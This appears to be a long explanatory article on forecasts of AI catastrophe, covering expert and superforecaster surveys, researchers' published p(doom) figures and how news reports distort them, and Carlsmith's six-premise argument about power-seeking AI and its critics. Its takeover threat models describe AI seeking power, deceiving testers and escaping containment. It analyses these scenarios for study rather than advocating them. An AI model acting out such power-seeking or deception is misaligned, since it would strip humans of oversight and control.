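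Rosenberg and colleagues then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures for the separate periods add up to more than 30% because each is a median. Over a thousand years, the two groups' estimates are similar, so part of the original gap reflects disagreement about timing. The gap also shrinks because the list includes outcomes much milder than extinction. On the narrower question of whether AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, the sceptics' median was 0.02% and the other group's was 12%, which is 600 times as high.

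### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The institute's more recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Participants estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They made separate estimates for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for experts:

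| AI-caused catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A forecaster can combine these conditional estimates into an overall probability by weighting each one by how likely she thinks its scenario is. If she shares these medians, gives rapid progress a 30% chance and, for simplicity, treats slow progress as the only alternative, her overall probability for 2100 is 0.30 × 10% + 0.70 × 2% = 4.4%.

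Experts expected rapid progress to increase the risk of AI catastrophe much more than it would increase some ordinary harms. Their median forecast of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 was about 50% higher under rapid progress than under slow progress ($70 billion versus $46 billion). Their forecast of the risk of catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 was five times as high. Participants said that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. The median expert also attributed about two-thirds of all risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI under rapid progress, compared with roughly 30% under slow progress.

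Superforecasters in the same wave gave a median probability of 70% that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. The tenth wave covered possible benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* mentions a ten-year rise in life expectancy among the gains forecasters associate with rapid progress.

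LEAP's first results can't supply the weights for the two scenarios, because they rest on a misreading of the survey question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. The survey had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of what had happened. Experts could give the same answer to that question while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway, would answer 23%. So would an expert who sees a 23% chance that everyone calls it rapid and a 77% chance that nobody does.

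This mistake doesn't affect the ninth wave's catastrophe figures, because those questions told participants to assume a scenario. However, the Effective Altruism Forum post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that even the slow scenario includes contested advances, such as robots that do housework. Progress could be slower than this scenario describes, so the 2% should not be taken as the experts' estimate for a world in which AI stalls.

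### Is one side missing the arguments?

Field thinks many doubters may not know AI safety research. He emailed his survey to 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about two-thirds from academics, 16% from people in industry and 9% from safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the fellowship programme that supported his study.

His respondents fell into two clusters. The first saw AI as a tool that humans control. They tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The second saw advanced AI as an agent that may escape control. They expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself, and they thought technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

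Many respondents did not know basic ideas from the safety literature. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term refers to the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

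This is weak evidence that ignorance causes doubt about the risks. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. People who are already worried may also be more likely to read the safety literature. To test the effect of new information, Field randomly gave each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, but a text that takes less than five minutes to read might be too short to change anyone's mind.

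The adversarial collaboration is a much stronger test of whether sceptics give low estimates because they are unfamiliar with the arguments. Its sceptics studied the arguments for weeks, could explain them accurately, and still ended with an estimate of 0.12%. Unfamiliarity therefore can't explain these superforecasters' low estimates, although it may help explain why some machine learning researchers dismiss the risk.

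### How much depends on who counts as an expert?

Much of the gap probably comes from how the experts were selected. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, without assuming anything about the speed of progress. Four years later, after AI had improved faster than forecasters expected, the median LEAP expert put the chance of a similar event at 10% even assuming rapid progress, and at 2% assuming slow progress. This difference seems more likely to come from who the two projects recruited than from experts in general becoming less worried. The tournament's experts included professional existential-risk researchers, who tend to give high estimates, as attendees of the 2026 summit on existential risk did.

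Superforecasters are a selected group too. In the forecasting competition that Rosenberg and colleagues cite as an example, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Most things change little over such a short period, so expecting little change helps a forecaster become a superforecaster. Nobody knows how well this habit works for forecasts to 2100.

### Different expectations about change and about people

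The sceptics in the collaboration tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes extinction within a few decades unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents and many of the large mammals there died out. Concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems first.

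The tournament's resolved questions count somewhat against the sceptics, because superforecasters underestimated how much AI would change. But the sceptics' case rested only partly on slow progress in AI research. Although they already thought that AI would outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100, they doubted that this would quickly give it power over the physical world, because robots might lag behind, some important tasks might still need people, and businesses take time to adopt new technology.

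The sceptics also expected people to act to reduce the risk. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that someone would develop powerful AI by 2100 but it would not be widely used, for instance because governments agreed to hold it back or because it cost too much. The median concerned participant gave this a 4% chance. Some LEAP participants likewise expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Concerned participants also considered society's response, and the most common reason they gave for lowering their estimates was new attention from policymakers.

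The two groups may roughly agree on whether governments will act. In LEAP's ninth wave, both the median expert and the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. They could still disagree about whether such measures would work.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how their estimates would change if, by 2030, AI systems killed large numbers of people in two separate events, the second worse than the first. Such events would suggest that AI was more dangerous than the sceptics believed and that society had failed to contain it after a clear warning. The median sceptic would then put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1.3%, about thirteen times the original figure but still far below the concerned group's initial 25%.

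## What do individual researchers and company leaders say, and how is it reported?

Well-known AI researchers and company leaders have put the risk of AI catastrophe anywhere from close to zero to 99.99%. Few of these figures can be compared directly, because the speakers mean different outcomes and often give no deadline or condition. News reports also tend to omit some of the details the speakers do give.

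### What the best-known estimates refer to

The table below lists eight estimates in alphabetical order. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) repeats the estimate that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gave the outlet in 2025. Axios also quotes Hinton and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his estimate in a video interview, reported in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave his in a video interview reported by SMARTmania. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, gave his in a lecture, published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally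 sounds the alarm* (2026). The remaining estimate comes from *The Problem*, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work. "Not stated" means that the quoted remark doesn't give that detail.

| Who | Where and when | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Interview, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated |
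| Christiano | Lecture, November 2026 | About 50% | AI takeover | Not stated | Developers build AI as fast as they can |
| Hinton | CNN, August 2026 | 10–20% | Extinction | Not stated | Not stated |
| Hubinger | Post on X, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | Not stated |
| Irving | Video, September 2026 | About 50% | Extinction | Not stated | Not stated |
| LeCun | Post on X, undated | No number; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom" | Not stated | Not stated |
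| MIRI's research leadership | Essay, undated | Over 90% | Extinction | Not stated | No aggressive policy response in the near term |
| Nanda | Video, September 2026 | At least 10% | Extinction | Not stated | Not stated |

Irving and Christiano both give a probability of about 50%, but Irving's estimate is for extinction, while Christiano's is for a takeover that many people might survive. Christiano also assumes that developers hurry as much as they can.

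The 90% figure is the institute's, and neither Yudkowsky nor Soares offers it as a personal estimate. Soares's own position is also conditional. The Carnegie Endowment introduces him as arguing that AI has put humanity on a path to extinction unless countries come together quickly to prevent it. Bengio is missing from the table because the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives no figure for him, though it names him next to Hinton as someone who has warned of catastrophic risks for years.

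### One researcher, several numbers

In 2023, Christiano told the podcast Bankless that there was perhaps a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die. He also said that the chance of doom might be closer to 50/50 shortly after AI reaches human level. Two articles about this conversation used different figures in their headlines. Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* gave 20%, while TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* gave 50%.

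Christiano then published a longer set of estimates, partly because he had seen people misinterpret the ones from the podcast. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Estimate in 2023 | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build, 7% by AI that those systems go on to build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% from a takeover, 9% from other causes, such as more destructive wars |
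| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from a takeover, 9% from those other deaths, 15% from other mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia |

A journalist could call any of these figures Christiano's p(doom), but none is an estimate of the chance of extinction, because by "most humans" he meant more than half. One commenter on the post, who put the third outcome at 80–90%, had thought Christiano's figure for it was closer to 20% than 50%.

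He also warned readers not to take the numbers too precisely, saying he might give 33% one day and 66% another without having learned anything new. He suggested treating the figures as having half a significant digit, so a change from 46% to 50% would mean nothing.

When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026, he described a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" but gave no percentage (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). In his November lecture he spoke of a "high risk" of takeover within three years, and explained that he had no quantitative model or comparable past events from which to derive a number. He then offered the coin flip for the case in which developers go as fast as they can, and said he hoped the real probability was much lower. *On Dwarkesh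 Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the risk over the next year is closer to 10% than to 1%.

Christiano's earlier 22% estimate of a takeover allowed for the precautions he expected people to take, while his later 50% estimate assumes a headlong rush, so the two figures don't show that his estimate has risen. In 2023 a commenter asked him about a world that made no effort to avoid takeover. He put the chance of a takeover by human-built AI in that world at about 50%, compared with his usual 15%. That condition is not identical to a headlong rush, but his answer to the most similar question has hardly changed.

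The timing has changed much more. His 2023 figures had no calendar date because the ten years began whenever powerful AI arrived. By November 2026 he saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. Zvi quotes him as saying that his most obvious past mistake was expecting slower progress. He probably also takes the danger more seriously. In 2023 he wrote that he had very little idea how real a problem takeover would be. In his September 2026 statement, according to Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people*, he pointed to recent incidents as evidence that the risks are no longer merely theoretical.

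### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the day before OpenAI announced Christiano's appointment, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, wrote on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". In remarks quoted by TechSpot, he said he thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to reach superintelligence first. The Washington Times (2026) reports that he saw some hope in agreements between American companies to limit their pace, but did not think the United States was on track to prevent a global race.

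Coxon also wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might "kill us all by the end of the decade", but did not give a probability. Hubinger replied within an hour and a half, agreeing with Coxon and putting his own estimate above 10% within the next decade. He said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that he also said "the risk from present models is low", so his estimate is about systems that nobody has built yet.

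Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on scalable oversight, also wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more worried. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post. Zeteo collected several more posts. Anna Wang of Anthropic said Coxon's view was common among her peers, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI thought humanity would need luck to avoid all the bad outcomes, but said he did not know his probability of literal extinction.

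These replies can't show how widespread the belief is inside the companies. Zeteo's list names nine people, including Coxon, and colleagues who thought he was wrong had less reason to say so publicly while his posts were spreading to millions of readers.

On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down. At the end of the month Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and motivations of AI systems, published video interviews on frominside.ai with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including Nanda and Irving. According to SMARTmania, Palisade acknowledges in the site's FAQ that the sample is selective. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were most likely to agree, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. It had also released only 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded,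 and only one of those 12 was with a speaker from Anthropic. The interviews are therefore a good source for what these people think and why, but an average of their estimates would be a poor guide to the views of AI researchers in general.

Polls suggest that most Americans want AI development to slow down, although these questions were not about how likely extinction is. Common Dreams reports that the day after Coxon resigned, Data for Progress released a poll of likely voters in which 68% supported and 25% opposed a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. In *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, Hendrix (2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. In January, 59% already said it was moving too quickly.

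### How details get lost

In its headline on Hubinger's estimate, the Los Angeles Times asks whether there is really a 10% chance that AI could kill us all, but leaves out his deadline. The article quotes him correctly, but the summary above it puts the chance at more than 10% "this decade". Hubinger had said within the next decade, which runs to 2036. Whoever wrote the summary may have confused his deadline with Coxon's. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would come to only about 4% by the end of 2030. The article also omits his remark that present models pose little risk, so a reader could easily think he was talking about today's chatbots.

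Other headlines give neither a probability nor a date. The headline "Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans" would be accurate whether the insiders thought the chance was 0.1% or 90%.

Christiano's claim in his November lecture changed even more as it passed from one outlet to the next. He said that for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". This ranks an AI accident above other causes of death, but it doesn't make dying from one more likely than not. Someone who put her chance of dying in an AI accident at 30%, and of dying from heart disease and cancer at 20% each, could agree with him and still think she would probably die of something else. In *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, which relies on Business Insider, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 says in the headline that "you" will most likely die in an accident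 caused by AI. It then reports in the first sentence that he warned that many people will most likely die this way in the near future.

Lists of p(doom) values can also make the estimates look more comparable than they are. Axios gives figures of around 20% for Musk, 10–25% for Amodei (for a "catastrophic outcome"), 10–20% for Hinton and 99.99% for Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. It warns that people define "doom" differently but doesn't say what each person meant, so readers can't tell from the list whether Amodei is more worried than Hinton. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* is somewhat better because it groups people by whether they think humans can control advanced AI, and cautions against direct comparison because definitions, deadlines and conditions vary. However, it still plots every estimate on the same 0–100% scale,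 which encourages readers to compare them directly.

Such lists also favour people who are willing to give a number. LeCun offers only a comparison with nuclear war. Antena 3 reports that Gary Marcus, a researcher and longtime critic of the AI industry, sees no credible way for humanity to go extinct in the near term, a view that can't be placed on a percentage scale.

Critics also sometimes turn a probability into a prediction. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) discusses Coxon's warning under the heading "AI will kill us all". He calls it irresponsible to predict that AGI will soon kill us all, and objects to the "unwarranted certainty" of such predictions. That complaint is fair about anyone who is certain, but Hubinger's figure is compatible with an almost 90% chance that humanity survives the decade.

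Axios suggests that much of the alarm arises because AI labs and the public understand the numbers differently. Inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas the public hears it as a safety warning, like an aircraft maker announcing a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Engineers can test aircraft and count failures, which nobody can do for extinction, but uncertainty doesn't make the number smaller. It is unsurprising if people are alarmed when a researcher sincerely gives a 10% chance that everyone will die.

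### Marketing, or pressure to play the risk down?

Sceptics and campaigners both suspect that money distorts what people in the industry say about the risk, but they disagree about the direction.

According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing", because it came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. The Los Angeles Times mentions another suspicion, that the leading companies talk about danger to encourage regulation that would keep out new competitors.

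Drake Thomas of Anthropic replied that he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. That may be true, but he gave up nothing by saying it. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind was more candid in her Palisade interview. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* quotes her as telling viewers to distrust what she says because the lab pays her.

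Evidence from people with less to gain is more useful. Turner and Irving no longer work for the companies they warn about. In the 2023 ESPAI round, university researchers gave the same median on the extinction questions as researchers in industry, which is hard to explain if the fear is mainly a sales technique. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic also plans to tell potential investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That warning is unlikely to be advertising, but it isn't strong evidence of sincerity either, because companies selling shares routinely list remote dangers to protect themselves from lawsuits. Even if the people giving these estimates are sincere, the estimates could still be wrong.

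Coxon made the opposite accusation, writing that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible but express fear in private. Outsiders can't check private conversations, though Marks's remark about senior employees is consistent with his claim. Employees in the Palisade interviews also said that AI labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. In its list, Simon Fraser University marks those who lead or co-founded frontier AI companies as having a conflict of interest, but says this is not an accusation of dishonesty.

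It is often impossible to tell whether a hedged statement about AI risk reflects caution or public relations. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) writes that the world is considerably closer to real danger than it was in 2023, and also that nothing in the essay is meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". An executive might include that disclaimer because he honestly doesn't know the likelihood or because he doesn't want to frighten customers.

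One could look for bias by comparing people who have left the companies with people who have stayed. Irving, who has left, gives an estimate five times the minimum given by Nanda, who still works at Google DeepMind. But leaving may not explain the difference, because the most worried people may be the most likely to leave. Nanda says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk.

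## How is an estimate built from an argument?

A researcher can show where her p(doom) comes from by breaking the path to catastrophe into steps, estimating how likely each step is, and multiplying the results. In the best-known example, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, put the chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. Readers who disagree can see which step they would change. But the result also depends on how the author divides the argument, and critics disagree about whether this makes catastrophe look too unlikely or too likely.

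### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". These AI systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
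|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
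| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The 65% for premise 4, for example, applies only to a world where people can build APS systems, have strong reasons to, and find safe ones much harder to make. Carlsmith multiplies the first four probabilities to get a 13.5% overall chance of reaching the trillion-dollar damage. The assumption matters because the premises are related. If misaligned AI had already done that much damage, that would be evidence that people are bad at controlling it and would make premise 5 more likely than it seems today.

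Carlsmith also explains how each premise might be false. Premise 2 would fail if collections of specialised systems could do most useful work without any of them making broad plans. Premise 3 might fail because, he thinks, training against every visible attempt to gain power could prevent much of this behaviour, and ordinary testing would expose many faulty systems unless they were actively deceiving the testers. Premise 4 might fail if smaller accidents came first and people learned from them. He questions premise 5 because a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and damage on that scale is very far from the end of human control.

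He asks readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. Any product of six uncertain numbers is this sensitive. Six premises at 90% each give 0.9⁶, or about 53%, while six at 70% give 12% and six at 50% give 1.6%. A forecaster who thinks every step is "fairly likely" could get almost any of these results.

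The 5% is a lower bound even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI before 2070, because such a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For instance, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for cases like this. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but didn't give new figures for the premises.

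Readers can also change one premise and keep the rest. Someone now certain that APS systems will be possible by 2070 would replace the 65% with 100%, which raises the total only to 7.9%. Most of Carlsmith's optimism in 2021 came from the later premises, so faster AI progress alone doesn't remove it.

### What the reviewers put in

Open Philanthropy invited outside reviewers to give their own probabilities. The overall probabilities in twelve published reviews range from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. The table compares Carlsmith's figures with those of five reviewers: the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, Neel Nanda, the philosophers David Wallace and David Thorstad, and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team.

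| | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Alignment harder | 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 5. Disempowerment | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
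| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Wallace and the engineer both estimated the risk at 2%. Wallace doubted that anyone would be able to build APS systems by 2070, but his other answers imply a risk of about 17% if they could. The engineer thought such systems were very likely but expected people to prevent the worst failures, so the same calculation gives only about 2.5%. News that APS systems were about to arrive should therefore raise Wallace's estimate much more than the engineer's.

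Thorstad's very low estimate comes mostly from his figures for premises 3 and 5, which multiply to one in 200,000. He wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and he doubted that disempowerment could be permanent.

Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Reviewers did not have to calculate their totals from the premises, and one of his objections was that estimates with many steps tend to be too low.

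### Do more steps make the answer too low?

Yudkowsky calls this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes his explanation, which uses the example of forecaster Nate Silver's analysis of Donald Trump's first campaign. Silver divided Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and badly underestimated his chances. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages using his existing view of Trump, without considering how much that view would change if Trump won the earlier ones.

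People using this method may also overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome, and they tend to choose middling probabilities for each step. As a result, anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing more steps.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares applies the criticism to Carlsmith's 5% estimate. Someone who tries to seem reasonably uncertain about every step will give each one a probability fairly close to 50%, and multiplying these gives about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate lies between those figures, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the multi-step format.

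His own answers show the effect on a small scale. For a three-premise version of the argument, he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he quickly estimated all six premises, he got 69%, though nothing about AI had changed. He thought both results were too low.

Carlsmith had written the three-premise version himself to check for this bias. His probabilities for it were 65%, 35% and 20%, which again give about 5%. This agreement is weak evidence against the objection, because he tried to keep the two sets of numbers consistent rather than reaching them independently.

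The more serious problem is correlation between the steps. It also affects a model by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines this model, which has four layers of protection. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. Failing that, powerful AI might have goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if every layer fails. If each has an even chance of failing, multiplying the chances gives 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Grossi argues that someone with no reason to favour either outcome should arrive at a higher figure than this because of how the layers are related.

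An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is careless about AI, and that each layer has an 80% chance of failing in a careless world and a 20% chance in a careful one. Each layer then has a 50% chance of failing overall, and treating the four layers as independent gives a risk of about 6%. But all four fail in 41% of careless worlds and almost never in careful ones, so the overall risk is about 21%, more than three times as high.

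The forecaster can still multiply here if she uses the right conditional probabilities, which are 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%. They rise because each failure makes it more likely that she lives in the careless world. If she uses 50% every time, she ignores the evidence from earlier failures.

Soares thinks premises 4 and 5 are linked in this way. He expects few AI systems to be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so premise 5 should be close to certain once premise 4 is true. In his published replies, Carlsmith was sympathetic and said he had been thinking about revising his 40% estimate for premise 5. Raising it to 80% would by itself double his overall estimate to about 10%.

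But he did not accept that the premises are all closely linked. The difficulty of alignment, for example, seems to have little to do with how soon powerful AI arrives or how well governments respond. And some predictions do require several unrelated things to happen, so multiplying their probabilities is the right way to judge them. His example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and, shortly afterwards, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them.

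Kaufman defends the method more generally, in reply to Yudkowsky's criticism of his estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of later revival, would work. He says that he did use conditional probabilities. For instance, he gave cost a low probability of being the obstacle because computers would probably be cheap if technology had advanced far enough to simulate a frozen brain. He also points out that businesses routinely predict how many visitors will become customers by estimating each step in between, and that this works better than guessing the total. The method succeeds there, but a company can count how many visitors complete each step, and nobody can make a similar count of civilisations that have got past premise 4.

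### Do fewer steps make it too high?

An argument with only one or two steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. In "We will build superintelligence, and it will take over," the second step includes failing to align the system, failing to notice the misalignment, and failing to stop the system afterwards. A vivid story can also seem more probable than it is, which may have affected answers to the ESPAI question about loss of control.

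Carlsmith shares some of this doubt about his own argument. He writes that the whole scenario feels like "a very specific way things could go", and that predictions of this kind are usually wrong. He tried to allow for this in his numbers, but says that this is difficult.

Soares responds that survival can be treated as the outcome that needs many things to go right. He gives a deliberately simple argument in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem of alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and work on it competently. Someone trying to sound moderate might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%. Multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival, so the same cautious style of estimation now produces a 77.5% chance of doom. Soares used these numbers to illustrate the format, not as his own estimates.

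Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but disputed that humanity needs all three conditions. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. The objection is fair, and sceptics can raise it against any list of conditions for catastrophe. Both sides have to ask whether a single failure would be enough for disaster or a single success enough for survival, because choosing which outcome to describe as a chain of steps doesn't settle the matter.

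Several separate routes to disaster raise the total. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the individual routes. Five independent routes at 5% each give about 23%, a little less than the 25% from simple addition, because more than one might happen. If all five depended entirely on the same cause and occurred together or not at all, the total would be only 5%.

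Carlsmith's estimate covers only one family of routes to catastrophe. It leaves out, for example, people using AI to seize power and forms of misalignment that don't involve power-seeking. Eli Lifland, another of the reviewers, put the risk from Carlsmith's scenario at 30% and the risk of any existential catastrophe from AI at 35–40%. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) discusses a paper by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman that tries to classify the ways AI might kill everyone and gives example scenarios for each class. A classification like this helps forecasters avoid overlooking a route or counting the same one twice.

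But listing routes to disaster can bias an estimate upward, just as a sceptic can bias it downward by inventing more steps, as in the multiple-stage fallacy. Twenty independent routes at 5% each give a 64% chance of disaster, so a pessimist can raise the total by inventing more scenarios. Many of the scenarios would also share causes, such as a race between companies, so treating them as independent would exaggerate the total.

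### Replacing each number with a range

A single figure for each step also doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is about it. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, tried to fix this by using a spread of answers for every step, and concluded that the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was about 1.6%.

Uncertainty about the steps in an argument can pull the median of their product far below the mean. If six independent steps are each equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%, the average for each step is 50%, and the average of the product is 1.6%, the same as if every step were known to be 50%. But the median product, with three low values and three high ones, is only about 0.07%. One low value makes the whole product small, and no later step can raise it because no probability exceeds 100%. Most combinations therefore carry very little risk. In the one case out of 64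 where all six values are high, the risk is 53%, and this case alone contributes more than half of the average.

To apply this to AI, Bates surveyed 42 readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and Astral Codex Ten about a modified version of Carlsmith's steps that assumed AGI would be built. A computer then picked one person's answer to each step at random, multiplied the answers, and repeated the process 5,000 times. The statistical method came from work on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of aliens.

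The simulated risks had a mean of about 9.6%, but just over half were below 3%, and about 5% were at least 50%. Bates therefore thought that we more likely than not live in a low-risk world, and recommended more research into whether we do. The most informative step was whether people could contain an AI trying to gain power. It was also the only step on which the 14 respondents who considered themselves experts clearly differed from the rest. They put the chance that containment would fail at about 75%, while the others put it at roughly 50%.

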